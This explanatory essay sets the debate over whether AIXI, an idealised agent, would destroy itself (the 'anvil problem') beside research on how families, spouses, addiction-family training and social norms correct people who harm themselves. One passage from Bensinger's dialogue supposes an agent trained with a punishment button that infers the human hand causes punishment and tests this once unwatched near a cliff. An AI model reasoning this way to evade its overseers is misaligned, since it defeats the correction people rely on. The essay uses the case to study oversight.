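# How Families, Medicine, Law and Social Norms Correct People Who Harm Themselves, and What AI Agents Would Need Instead

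## Do humans show that an agent can cope without understanding itself?

Self-damage is harm that an agent does to its own body, mind, memory or ability to act, whether or not it intends the harm. People damage themselves by drinking, mixing medicines, starving or diving into shallow water. Some of this damage affects the brain, which a person needs in order to notice the damage. Most people still get through life without serious self-damage, although almost none of them could explain how a brain produces a mind.

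Researchers in AI theory disagree about what this shows. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, takes it as a sign that a capable agent can look after itself even with a false picture of what it is. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, answers that people's picture of themselves is roughly right in the ways that matter. A commenter on one of Bensinger's essays, under the screen name Cyan, wrote that Cyan's children were alive because their parents had been watching them. If adults similarly depend on other people watching over them, human survival is weak evidence about what an agent could manage alone.

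### AIXI and the anvil

The argument started over AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a number, the reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule for the action at step *k* as follows:

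$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easier to read from the right. The last sum runs over the programs *q* that print exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* when a universal computer *U* runs them on the agent's actions. The length of a program in bits is ℓ(*q*), and each extra bit halves its weight. The bracket adds up the rewards until a final step *m*. The alternating terms in front look ahead by averaging over what the world might do, taking the best reply, and averaging again. No computer can carry out the whole calculation, so AIXI serves as a standard for real systems to approximate.

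Each "max" in the formula stands for a later choice that AIXI is assumed to make well, so the formula can't represent a future in which AIXI's ability to choose has been damaged. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but has no reason to fear that the game will change them.

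Demski and Garrabrant call the player Alexei and contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so her actions can change or destroy the thing that does her thinking. Every human is in Emmy's position, and so is any AI that runs on a physical computer. Naturalized induction is the unsolved problem of how such an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it. The anvil problem is the resulting practical worry that an agent unable to represent itself as a physical object may destroy itself, as if dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

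*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue between a critic of the theory and an invented defender, argues that AIXI would probably expect to see more of the same after the anvil landed. An AIXI that had always been in a laboratory would expect to keep seeing it. If it had learned that grit on the camera lens blurs the picture, it might expect that smashing the camera would clear the view. AIXI makes these mistakes because it favors short programs. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then halts needs an extra instruction that nothing in the past calls for, so some simpler program that carries on will outweigh it.

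Bensinger's charge goes a little too far. In a much later comment on the essay, Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter on the theory, pointed out that some programs run forever without printing anything more. AIXI can therefore give some probability to its input ending, and in some cases that could be its leading hypothesis. The charge holds up better in a narrower form: AIXI cannot trace a change in its own choices to a change in the physical object that makes them.

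Theorists have proved less about this than the confident tone of the debate suggests. The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with everything else, and Wyeth and Hutter remark that people usually assume this fails without proving it. They did find one bad case, a world that only copies the agent's last action back to it, where some sequence of actions makes the repaired agent's predictions go wrong and stay wrong. But an adversary picks that sequence in the proof, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose it itself. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the probabilities to sum to one, the agent does learn to predict any deterministic environment.

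### Souls, drugs and toddlers

Hutter doubts that the anvil problem matters in practice. According to Wyeth, who has since founded AIXI Labs, where Hutter is research director, Hutter argues that people believed in an immaterial soul for most of history and mostly got along fine, so dualism by itself does not kill anyone. Wyeth also reports a second argument, that an agent with a camera will watch itself act, as a person writing a note can see the hand and the pen, and will build up a model of its own hardware. It might miss only the part that produces and stores its choices. Both reports are second-hand, and Wyeth offers the second only as a rough summary.

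That exception is awkward because the anvil threatens the very part that produces the choices. The argument from souls has a different weakness. A commenter called V_V observed beneath Bensinger's essay that religious people wear helmets where heavy things might fall and go to hospital when they are ill. Whatever they say about the soul, they also believe that a blow to the head is bad for the mind, and they act on that belief. AIXI can't hold both beliefs. Its dualism is built into its equation, and another commenter noted that it is "structurally unable to believe otherwise", which may not be true of humans. So the history of belief in souls shows that people can safely hold a false doctrine when something else guides their actions. Hutter still has to say what would guide AIXI's actions instead, and the camera is the best candidate so far.

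In Bensinger's own account, people form approximately accurate models of how new drugs, foods and injuries will affect their minds, and mostly act on those models. The dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI* gives the example of a hallucinogen that someone has never tried. This person has no experience of the drug, but other people and mice have taken it, and a person who thinks "I am the same sort of thing as they are" can apply the results to themselves. People learn about death and brain damage in the same way, by watching them happen to others. AIXI can predict what a drug will do to every human in the room and still have no grounds for applying that prediction to itself.

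It is a good account of how a sensible adult decides whether to take a pill, but it was soon challenged as an explanation of why people in general are still alive. In reply to the essay's remark that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, Cyan wrote that Cyan's own children would long since have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake without "precautions taken by and active monitoring by their parents".

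Bensinger agreed. He thought a naturalized design, which lets an agent represent itself as part of the world, might be necessary for reasoning well about changes to oneself, but that a learner would also need other things, such as a large and representative body of experience. For him, the key question was whether AIXI "ever grows up into a consistently rational agent". On this view, children gather data while their parents keep them alive, and AIXI should be compared with an adult.

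This seems right, but it assumes that people stop needing monitoring when they grow up. Spouses, doctors, employers and pharmacists might instead take over the monitoring from parents, and adults would drop anvils on their heads just as rarely. A commenter named Gunnar Zarncke made a similar point in an exchange with Bensinger. Zarncke had claimed that humans grasp death no more deeply than AIXI does, and Bensinger had answered that adults would then routinely drop literal anvils on their heads. Zarncke replied that the body and society coerce people into sensible models of themselves, and that AIXI would also behave if it were coerced in the same way. Bensinger's point about the anvils shows that adults have something AIXI lacks, but it doesn't show how much of that is inside their heads.

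Pain is one obvious way that people cope without self-knowledge or supervision. When another commenter proposed it as the human solution, Bensinger replied that it works for some purposes but does little to stop people texting while driving or drinking too much. Where pain and abstract reasoning both fail, Bensinger wrote, "young or unreflective humans" depend on an adult supervisor or on the intelligence that evolution has built into them. It is hard to say how many adults are sometimes unreflective in this sense.

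### Mistakes that no learner survives

Some critics think the dispute over self-representation misses the point, because an agent can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors. In a forest where one mushroom in ten is deadly, an agent that understood its own embodiment perfectly but knew nothing about mushrooms would do no better than AIXI. A commenter on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, another post on the forum LessWrong, argued similarly that an agent able to rewrite its own code from the first moment would very probably replace itself with something useless, and that this threatens every agent that starts without detailed information about its environment, whatever its design. V_V asked how any learner copes in a world with states it cannot leave, and suggested that humans do it by "a combination of innate priors and tutoring".

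Bensinger responded by distinguishing two causes of fatal mistakes. A newborn who has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone makes mistakes from ignorance, which more experience corrects. AIXI makes some of its mistakes because it starts from the wrong assumptions, and more experience of the usual kind will not correct those.

The distinction between lacking data and lacking a concept is sound, but it matters less at the moment of danger than Bensinger implies. A parent can catch a child at the top of the stairs without knowing which the child lacks, because the parent already understands stairs. The distinction matters much more later, since a learner who only lacked data will eventually be able to use the stairs unwatched, while one with the wrong concept will always need someone watching.

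In Bensinger's dialogue, the defender proposes training AIXI by reward and punishment, with a human watching it and pressing a punishment button whenever it goes near a cliff. The critic replies that AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers think is deadly, which is not the same as what is deadly. Small, passing punishments would not teach it to fear a permanent loss, so it might still jump to find out whether a large reward lay at the bottom. It would also notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and infer that without the hand there would be no punishment. A good reasoner would test that idea the first time it was alone near a cliff.

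### Wyeth's modified AIXI

Wyeth thinks a fairly small change to AIXI would deal with the anvil problem. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the fault with a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms. It plans its own actions but does not predict them, so after each disaster it would go back in, planning to behave properly this time. It would treat its misbehavior as if a clumsy friend had held the controller for a while, and would learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves.

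The modified version, which Wyeth worked out with Hutter and now calls hardened AIXI, treats its past differently.

1. It keeps its record of what it has observed and ignores its record of what it did.
2. From the observations alone it works out, step by step from the beginning, what it would have chosen to do at each point.
3. Its observations include pictures of its own behaviour, because its camera can see its arm. It can therefore compare the action it would have chosen with the action it sees.
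4. Where the two differ, it treats the difference as a fact about the world and looks for the simplest rule that predicts it. Actions go astray in the room with the radiation, say, or when someone holds a magnet to the casing.
5. It extends the rule. If slight tampering with a certain box spoils its actions for a minute, crushing the box could well spoil them for good, and with them all future reward.

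An agent that reasons like this will leave the anvil alone without ever representing its choices as the product of a machine. Wyeth has proved that when something interferes with the agent's actions according to a computable rule, hardened AIXI does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would in a game whose rules included the interference. The last step, from slight tampering to the anvil, is an informal argument. Both the proof and the argument concern the ideal agent. A real machine would run an approximation, and Wyeth has not been able to show how an approximation would regard its earlier mistakes once it had more computing power.

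Step 4 needs examples that the agent can survive. In Wyeth's argument, engineers provide them. Before they connect the agent to anything powerful, they show it plenty of data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. Wyeth compares these engineers to parents, and the comparison fits, because somebody who already knows that the box matters must choose which experiments are safe, keep the dangerous equipment out of reach during the lessons, and decide when the lessons have gone on long enough. The best worked-out defence of the view that an agent can do without understanding itself therefore still relies on someone in the role of Cyan's parents.

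Wyeth's successor design gives the agent more self-understanding. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations and plans only one step ahead, so it does not assume that it will be in control later. It can therefore learn about corruption without a special patch, but it can also doubt itself. Wyeth describes a strong swimmer who wants to reach the next island but stays on the beach because they might choose to sink once in the water. Wyeth acknowledges a gap in the proof of a theorem meant to show that enough self-trust solves this problem.

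Hutter has also moved in this direction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) describes agents that predict their own behaviour as part of the universe they live in, and that expect similar agents to act alike in similar situations. The paper is about cooperation, but an agent that can reason from itself to others of its kind has half of what Bensinger's drug-taker relies on, the other half being the ability to reason from others back to itself.

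### Oversight and the five steps of correction

The parents and engineers in these examples practise correction, which is anything others do to prevent, stop or repair the damage an agent does to itself. Its five steps are noticing, judging, intervening, restoring, and handing back control. Oversight is the arrangement of people, rules and institutions that makes correction possible, and it stays in place even when nothing goes wrong.

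Suppose a retired man is sleeping badly and starts taking an over-the-counter antihistamine every night, then two. These drugs can cloud an older person's memory. His wife *notices* that he has told her the same story twice at breakfast and left the gas on. She then has to *judge* whether the cause is tiredness, age, grief or the tablets, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify interfering in another adult's decision. She *intervenes* by ringing the pharmacist and persuading him to stop. *Restoring* him takes a few weeks, during which he sleeps badly, she keeps an eye on the stove, and his memory clears. Finally, she stops counting his tablets and *hands back control* of his medicines.

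The man would have struggled to notice the problem himself because the tablets were dulling his memory. His wife could also have failed at any of the five steps. She might have blamed his forgetfulness on age, or hidden the box without doing anything about the sleeplessness that led him to take the tablets. Or she might have kept managing his pills for years after he was well, which would have protected him from the tablets but taken away his control over his own medication.

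There are three hypotheses about how much of this man's safety was his own doing. The first is that people cope mainly on their own, because they have sound enough models of themselves, along with pain and instinct, and oversight adds only a little. If so, a competent adult who loses a spouse or moves out of a doctor's reach should do about as well as before. The second is that people cope mainly because of their surroundings. If so, people of very different good sense should do about equally well under the same arrangements, and badly once those arrangements end. The third is that coping depends on the person and the surroundings together, so the same oversight helps one person a great deal and another little. People would then also contribute to their own safety by seeking oversight and putting up with it, as when someone tells a doctor the truth or gives a friend the car keys before the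 first drink.

Trials and natural experiments that add or remove oversight can help distinguish these hypotheses. Simply comparing supervised and unsupervised people can't, because sensible people also tend to have sensible people around them. Hutter's argument requires something close to the first hypothesis to be true. If either of the others is closer to the truth, the fact that humans cope is no reassurance about an AI agent that can edit its own memory and instructions, as some now can, unless someone else is able to intervene when it goes wrong.

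## How do families keep their members from harming themselves?

A two-year-old doesn't know that a kettle scalds or that a pond is deep, and can't safely find out by trying. Parents put hazards out of reach, with a stair gate or a lock on the cupboard where they keep the bleach. They interrupt the child, such as by catching a hand on its way to the stove, and they teach, mostly by repeating themselves. They also let some mistakes happen, because a child who tumbles off the bottom step learns about falling and gets only a bruise. Parents have to judge which falls to allow, as the engineers in Wyeth's argument have to judge which tampering to allow.

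*Risk factors of in-home unintentional injuries* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2022) lists the three main causes of injuries at home as risky behaviour by the child, poor supervision and hazards in the house. To some extent, parents can make up for one by reducing another. For example, they don't need to watch a child as closely near a pond once they have fenced it.

Some of the strongest figures on supervision come from Bangladesh. *Caregiver Supervision Practices and Risk of Childhood Unintentional Injury Mortality in Bangladesh* (Khatlani, Alonge and colleagues, 2017) compared 126 children under five who had died of unintentional injuries, mostly drowning, with 378 similar children who were alive. The children who died had 3.3 times the odds of being unsupervised, according to the systematic review *Prevention of childhood unintentional injuries in low- and middle-income countries*. The 95%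 confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 7.0, so the effect could be fairly modest or very large. The comparison adjusted for the family's economic position and the caregiver's age, education, occupation and marital status. However, it relied on caregivers' memories over a year, and a mother whose child has drowned may judge her own attention more harshly than one whose child is alive.

Having an adult nearby didn't always protect children. Those whose caregivers were 65 or older were at greater risk, and Khatlani and colleagues suggest that some grandparents could not keep up with a toddler or get to the water in time. They recommend low-cost village crèches, where trained adults would watch the children. If the crèches work, it would suggest that children are protected by attentive adults who can move quickly, and that these adults are usually family but don't have to be.

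### Wives, husbands and obligations

Adults are harder to supervise. A parent can carry a toddler away from the pond, but a wife who thinks her husband drinks too much has no such power over him, and he may know as much about alcohol as she does. Debra Umberson, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave an influential account of what the wife can do instead in *Family Status and Health Behaviors* (1987).

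Families restrain their members through what Umberson calls social control, which takes two forms. Direct control is what one person does to influence another's habits, as when a wife counts her husband's drinks, asks him to stop at two, changes what she cooks or threatens to leave. Indirect control comes from a person's own sense of obligation. A father who has to drive his daughter to school at eight may go to bed sober without anyone telling him to. It is hard to separate his part in this from that of his surroundings, because he restrains himself but might do so less if his daughter moved out.

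In a national sample, Umberson found that married people and people with children at home had fewer unhealthy habits. Umberson (1992), in *Gender, marital status and the social control of health behavior*, followed a national panel with 3,617 people in 1986 and 2,867 in 1989. Marriage increased other people's attempts to control a person's health substantially more for men than for women, and the people making these attempts were more often women. People whose marriages ended between the two surveys picked up worse habits, while those who got married changed little.

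The last result is odd if monitoring explains the effect of marriage, because gaining a spouse should then improve habits about as much as losing one worsens them. Perhaps the newlyweds already lived together, so the monitoring had started before the wedding. But divorce and bereavement also make people miserable, which can lead them to drink. Bad habits can also end a relationship. *Health behaviors and union dissolution among parents of young children* reports that couples in which both parents smoked were more likely to split up later.

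Wives might do most of the controlling because they are women, or because they are married to men, who give them more to object to. To test this, Umberson, Donnelly and Pollitt, in *Social control in marriage* (2018), surveyed both spouses in 171 lesbian, 124 gay and 124 heterosexual marriages. Both explanations were partly right. Women were more likely than men to act covertly, for example by watering down the alcohol in the house, whether they had married a man or a woman. Women married to men were the most likely to tell a spouse outright to stop, and men married to women were the least likely. Both men and women wanted more change in men's drinking than in women's, and men's higher alcohol use accounted for the difference.

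So spouses seem to direct their efforts at real problems, but the efforts aren't always welcome. Women married to women appreciated them much more than women married to men did. Some of those with the most to gain, people who were heavier or less active than their spouse, were more likely to be irritated or to take no notice. The survey doesn't show whether anyone's health improved.

### Do healthy people simply marry?

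Healthy, sober people may find it easier to marry and stay married, so their spouses may deserve less credit for their health and sobriety. Wood, Goesling and Avellar's *The Effects of Marriage on Health*, a research review for the US health department, therefore gave most weight to studies that followed the same people into and out of marriage and compared each person with themselves over time.

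On this stricter test, marriage still reduces heavy drinking among both young women and young men. It is also associated with less marijuana use, mainly among men. These results conflict with Umberson's finding that getting married changed little, perhaps because the later evidence comes mostly from young adults, who may have more heavy drinking to give up. For smoking, the studies that Wood and colleagues reviewed show no consistent effect. Marriage also leads both men and women to gain weight, typically less than five pounds, and weaker evidence suggests that married people, particularly men, exercise less. Researchers have also linked parenthood to inactivity and weight gain.

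Social control explains the drinking better than it explains the weight. A husband's drunkenness bothers a sober wife, but his overeating doesn't, and although she is best placed to notice it, she is eating the same dinner. Spouses can also draw each other into harmful habits. *Relationships on the rocks*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 10,553 couples, found that each partner's drinking has a small influence on the other's over time.

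Close families don't reliably have healthy habits either. In *Family Solidarity and Health Behaviors*, Grzywacz and Marks (1999) compared seven health behaviours among 3,485 American adults with how often they saw their relatives, how well they got on and how obliged they felt. Some results fitted Umberson's theory, particularly for men, but in a number of other cases family ties made no difference or went with worse habits.

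Living with another adult may matter more for health than being married. *Marital Status and Women's Health Revisited* (1989) reports that divorced and separated women had more illness than married women, but that the difference disappeared after accounting for the presence of another adult. The study compares different groups of women, so selection could still affect the result. Still, it suggests that a sister or a lodger might protect a woman's health in some of the ways a husband does.

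These results suggest that adults don't cope entirely on their own, since the same people drink less once they marry. But their surroundings probably don't determine nearly everything either, since marriage apparently doesn't change smoking as much as drinking.

### Persuasion, pressure and hiding the cigarettes

Early theorists thought that social control improved people's habits but made them unhappy. *Influence in Relationships* (2015), a meta-analysis by Craddock and colleagues, compared three models and found the most support for a revised version of this view, in which the effect depends on the tactic. Encouragement and persuasion tend to go with better habits and better feelings, while pressure and criticism tend to go with bad feelings and little improvement in habits.

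Most of the studies behind that conclusion compared different people at a single time, so nagging might look useless only because people with the worst habits get nagged the most. *How Do People Experience and Respond to Social Control From Their Partner* provides better evidence from three studies in which people kept daily diaries about smoking or exercise. Positive control, such as talking the habit over, was linked to healthier behaviour and a better mood. Pressure had no link to the behaviour, but it was linked to a worse mood and more resistance. It is still uncertain what causes what, since a partner may find it easier to be encouraging on a day when things are already going well.

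Persuasion doesn't always work. *Health-Related Social Control and Perceived Stress Among High-Risk Latina Mothers* cites some studies in which it changed people's behaviour and others in which it didn't. *Marital status and gender differences in managing a chronic illness* reports that persuasion was associated with better eating among married patients, but that patients responded to control with both hostility and appreciation.

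Some people respond by hiding what they do. *Health-Related Social Control over Physical Activity* describes research in which older adults who felt better about being looked after were more likely to hide unhealthy habits. For example, a man who is touched by his wife's concern may smoke behind the garage to avoid disappointing her. She then believes he has quit and stops looking, so she no longer notices the behavior she would need to correct, even though neither of them is hostile.

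### Training the relatives of people with addictions

In Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), a therapist works alone with the relative of someone who drinks or takes drugs and refuses treatment, and teaches the relative how to influence that person. Researchers have randomly assigned relatives to CRAFT or to an alternative, so the tendency of sensible people to have sensible families can't explain a difference in outcomes between the groups.

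Suppose a man comes home drunk most Thursdays. His wife puts him to bed, cleans up, and rings his employer in the morning to say he has flu. In CRAFT, she would first work out what sets off the drinking and what he gets from it. She would learn to make sober evenings pleasant, with small rewards such as a favourite meal, and to withdraw her company when he drinks and leave him to ring his own employer. She would also practise raising the subject of treatment when he might listen, and arrange for him to be seen quickly if he agreed. The training also covers her own life and happiness, which his drinking has probably crowded out.

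Withdrawing rewards is meant to be unpleasant for the drinker, and it could provoke violence. *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats* (Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes a safety plan and training in spotting the early signs of violence.

The two traditional alternatives to CRAFT are the Johnson Institute intervention and Al-Anon. In a Johnson intervention, the family confronts the drinker together and issues an ultimatum. Al-Anon, a fellowship for the families of drinkers, teaches its members to accept that they are powerless to change the drinking. *Engaging the Unmotivated in Treatment for Alcohol Problems* (Miller, Meyers and Tonigan, 1999) compared all three and found that 64% of the drinkers entered treatment with CRAFT, 30% with the Johnson approach and 13% with Al-Anon. This measure puts Al-Anon at a disadvantage, because Al-Anon doesn't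 aim to get drinkers into treatment. Relatives who succeeded with CRAFT needed only four or five sessions on average, according to *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*.

Archer, Harwood and colleagues (2020), in *Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry*, pooled 11 randomized comparisons and found that this training for relatives (CRAFT) roughly doubled the rate of treatment entry (rate ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.75). They rated 12 of the 14 studies in their wider review as weak. People counted as having entered treatment if they attended at least one session, and researchers generally learned of this from the relatives, who knew which training they had received.

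CRAFT had no measurable effect for gamblers, with a rate ratio of 0.98. The review gives the same figure for CRAFT delivered through a workbook, evidently because the same three comparisons make up both groups. These trials therefore can't show whether CRAFT doesn't work for gambling or whether relatives need a person to teach them. Archer and colleagues point out that gambling is harder to detect than drunkenness, so a wife may not know when to reward her husband for not gambling.

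Later trials have been less favourable to CRAFT. Hellum and colleagues randomly assigned 18 public alcohol clinics in Denmark to offer 249 relatives group CRAFT, individual CRAFT, or a self-help book. A Swedish team compared CRAFT with ordinary counselling for 113 parents of young adults who used alcohol or drugs hazardously. The team stopped recruiting early because an interim analysis indicated that neither would prove better, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *Does an intervention for concerned significant others increase treatment seeking*. *Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) goes digital* (Macky, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of online CRAFT with 45 relatives of people with opioid problems.

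| Trial | CRAFT | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, problem drinkers | 64% | 30% confrontation, 13% Al-Anon |
| Hellum and colleagues, problem drinkers, at three months | 29% | 15% self-help book |
| Swedish trial, young adults (Recovery Research Institute) | 33% | 31% counselling |
| Macky and colleagues, opioid users | 77% in groups, 73% individually | 40% online peer support |

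The percentages are the shares who entered treatment or, in the Swedish trial, sought any kind of help. Chance could explain the differences in the last three rows, and the Danish researchers lost track of 40% of the relatives within three months. The alternatives in these trials were also much closer to CRAFT than Al-Anon is. The Danish book taught the same eight topics, and the Swedish counsellors also discussed which of the parents' responses had worked. The specific package may matter less than the early trials implied, but these results don't show that relatives can't help.

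The newest meta-analysis, *Affected other interventions* (Merkouris, Rodda and Dowling, 2022), reviewed 20 trials of programmes for relatives, five of them based on CRAFT, and compared the programmes with little or no help. It reports a benefit for treatment entry, with a risk ratio of 0.86. That ratio is a benefit only if it counts the people who stayed out of treatment, in which case the programmes reduced their number by about 14%. The meta-analysis found no benefit on any pooled outcome four to eleven months after the programmes ended.

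In these trials, training the wife made the husband somewhat more likely to see a doctor, although nobody had improved his understanding of alcohol or of himself. The family notices the problem, judges it and intervenes, but its contribution largely ends when treatment begins, and professionals do much of the restoring. In most of the trials with larger effects, about a third of the drinkers and drug users still stayed away from treatment, so much depends on the person the family is trying to help.

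### What families do badly

A wife who calls her husband's employer to excuse his absence after drinking is protecting his job. Each call is reasonable on its own, but together the calls hide the consequences of his drinking from the one person who could stop it. She still has to judge which consequences to let him face, since a reprimand at work may teach him something but a night asleep in the snow could kill him. Parents make the same kind of judgement when they watch a child on the stairs.

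Some families harm their own members. *Longitudinal evidence of the influence of early life circumstances* cites research from Norway and the United States in which adults who had suffered abuse or serious dysfunction at home as children were more likely to smoke, eat badly and exercise little. Addiction and violence between partners also often occur together. The Swedish trial excluded parents whose son or daughter had been violent towards them in the past year, so its results come from safer households. In one early CRAFT study that Archer and colleagues describe, 83% of parents got an adult child into treatment, compared with 31% of other relatives. The researchers suggested that parents did better because they worried less about violent retaliation.

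Watching somebody for years is also exhausting. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Association between Sleep Deprivation in Caregivers and Risk of Injury among Toddlers* that lack of sleep impairs attention and mood, which supervision depends on. Relatives of people with addictions have high rates of distress, and about a quarter of Australian adults say they live with someone who has a drink or drug problem, according to *Clinicians' experiences of delivering online Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)*. Merkouris and colleagues found that programmes for relatives moderately reduce the relatives' depression, at least until the programme ends.

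Many people have no one who tries to stop them from harming themselves. In the study of chronic illness, married men reported the most attempts by others to influence their health, and unmarried men the fewest. Older adults have fewer people who try to influence them than younger adults do. CRAFT works through a relative who is still in touch or wants to be, so it can't help someone who has driven everyone away. Relatives are also often the ones who call a psychiatrist, or whom a court appoints to make decisions for someone who no longer can, so a person without a family may lack several kinds of correction at once.

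## How do social norms protect people who do not know the danger?

People without a family still have neighbours, workmates and strangers who react to what they do. If a man lights a cigarette in a friend's kitchen, the friend will probably open a window, and next time the man may smoke outside. A social norm is a practice that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. They usually learn it by copying others, often before they can explain it, and they risk gossip, shame or exclusion if they break it. Norms can be enforced without officials, and the people who enforce them needn't know what they are for, so in principle a norm could protect a whole village from a danger that nobody there understands.

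### Fish that pregnant women don't eat

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of them carry ciguatera toxins, which come from a single-celled organism that lives among seaweed. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predators tend to be the most dangerous to eat. The poisoning causes vomiting, aching joints and a sensation that cool water burns the skin. It can also harm a foetus, and the toxin can pass into breast milk. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) found that 58% of a random sample of 60 adults in three villages had been poisoned at least once.

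The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods they avoided while pregnant or breastfeeding. During pregnancy, more than 87% avoided each of five animals: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. All five can be toxic, and villagers eat them at other times. Almost nobody avoided staples such as yams and cassava.

The researchers compared each woman's rate of fish poisoning at different times of life, because too few women broke the taboos to compare them with those who kept them. They interviewed 75 women about their 269 pregnancies. The rate was 7% a year in ordinary adulthood, 4.3% in pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding, which is about 60% lower than in ordinary adulthood. For pregnancy, the paper's headline figure is a fall of 30%, which is less than these rates imply. That figure seems to cover only the final 28 weeks, leaving out the early months, when nausea puts many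 women off fish altogether.

The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference, they prevent roughly one poisoning for every four women over a lifetime. This benefit is worth having, but no woman could detect it by tracking her own illnesses.

Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding might lower the rate. The figures also depend on women remembering when they fell ill. But breastfeeding women need more food and often crave fish, which should have raised the rate.

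The women knew about fish poisoning but could only partly explain the rule, which was better than their reasons for it. Henrich and Henrich report in the study's *Electronic Supplementary Information* that villagers have a name for poisonous fish, *ika gaga*, and know most of the worst ones. They don't count sharks or turtles as *ika gaga*, yet pregnant women avoid those too. Most women thought that eating the forbidden species would hurt the baby, but they disagreed about how. Some said that shark would give it rough skin, or that moray eel would give it smelly joints. Many didn't know what would happen, because they had never heard of anyone eating a particular fish while pregnant, and a few said that nothing would happen.

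Most of them said that if a woman broke the rule, people would be angry and somebody would advise or scold her. Nobody mentioned anything harsher, and they seemed to think a talking-to would be enough.

Most women had learned the taboos from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience. If daughters copied only their mothers, small mistakes would pile up over the generations. Henrich and Henrich think a second kind of copying keeps the taboos accurate. In two of the villages, almost a quarter of women had also learned from "wise women", whom others respect for their knowledge of medicine and childcare. If women who eat well tend to have healthier children and gain more respect, other women will copy them, and good rules will spread without anyone testing them.

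In the third village, where a resort had opened in 1992 and employed about three-quarters of the adults, nobody mentioned wise women. Henrich and Henrich suspected that people there had started to admire commercial success instead. If so, they expected the taboos to drift away from the toxic species over the next few generations. The villagers would have trouble noticing this drift because they don't know what the taboos are for, which is a serious weakness of knowledge that nobody can state.

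Some of the Fijian women also avoided harmless foods. About a fifth avoided pork and a similar share avoided freshwater eels, perhaps because the eels look like morays. Elsewhere, taboos often seem to do more harm than good. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women gave up nutritious foods such as eggs, milk and fruit, and contrasts them with the Fijian case. *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, a study from Ghana, notes that such prohibitions usually don't match medical advice. The Fijian case shows that a custom can protect people who don't fully understand it, but a custom's age is not enough reason to assume that it probably does.

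### Rules for getting drunk or high

Norms can also protect people who know something is dangerous and want to do it anyway. In *Drug, Set, and Setting* (1984), the psychiatrist Norman Zinberg argues that a drug's effects depend on the user's expectations and surroundings as well as its chemistry. The book opens with Carl, a 26-year-old graduate student who used heroin occasionally and, like his parents, drank moderately.

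Zinberg attributes much of this control to rituals and sanctions. Rituals are customary ways of taking a drug, such as having wine with dinner. Sanctions are shared rules about whether and how to take it, such as knowing one's limit. The groups Zinberg studied had similar rituals and sanctions for illegal drugs, such as keeping heroin for weekends or taking LSD only in a pleasant place with people one trusts. Groups also look after members who take too much. Zinberg observes that when someone at a middle-class cocktail party has had a drink or two too many, the others may react with amused tolerance and see that person home.

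According to *Social Behavior Public Policy and Nonharmful Drug Use*, the people Zinberg interviewed had kept their drug use under control for several years on average, while holding conventional jobs that many of them cared about. One heroin user was proud of eight years' work for a union. But Zinberg sought out people whose use was under control, so we can't tell from the interviews how many others followed the same rules and became addicted. People with good self-control may also find it easier to follow a rule such as using heroin only on weekends.

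Somebody has to teach a beginner the rules for using a drug. Parents can show a teenager how to drink moderately, but few can do the same for heroin. *The Effectiveness of the Subculture in Developing Rituals and Social Sanctions* (Harding and Zinberg, 1977) describes a widespread American belief that illegal drugs overpower anyone who takes them. People who believe this can only advise abstinence, so those who don't abstain have to learn from other users.

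Norms may even govern people who are already drunk. *Drunken Comportment* (1969), by Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton, compared drinking in many societies and found that drunkenness didn't reliably make people violent or disorderly. The Camba of eastern Bolivia, for example, drank almost pure alcohol until they passed out, but rarely fought. The book concludes that people learn what their society "knows" about drunkenness, act accordingly, and so confirm it (quoted in Danish in Orbe, *Opfindelsen af alkoholisme*). Where people treat being drunk as an excuse, they take liberties they wouldn't take sober, but usually only up to a limit that everyone recognizes.

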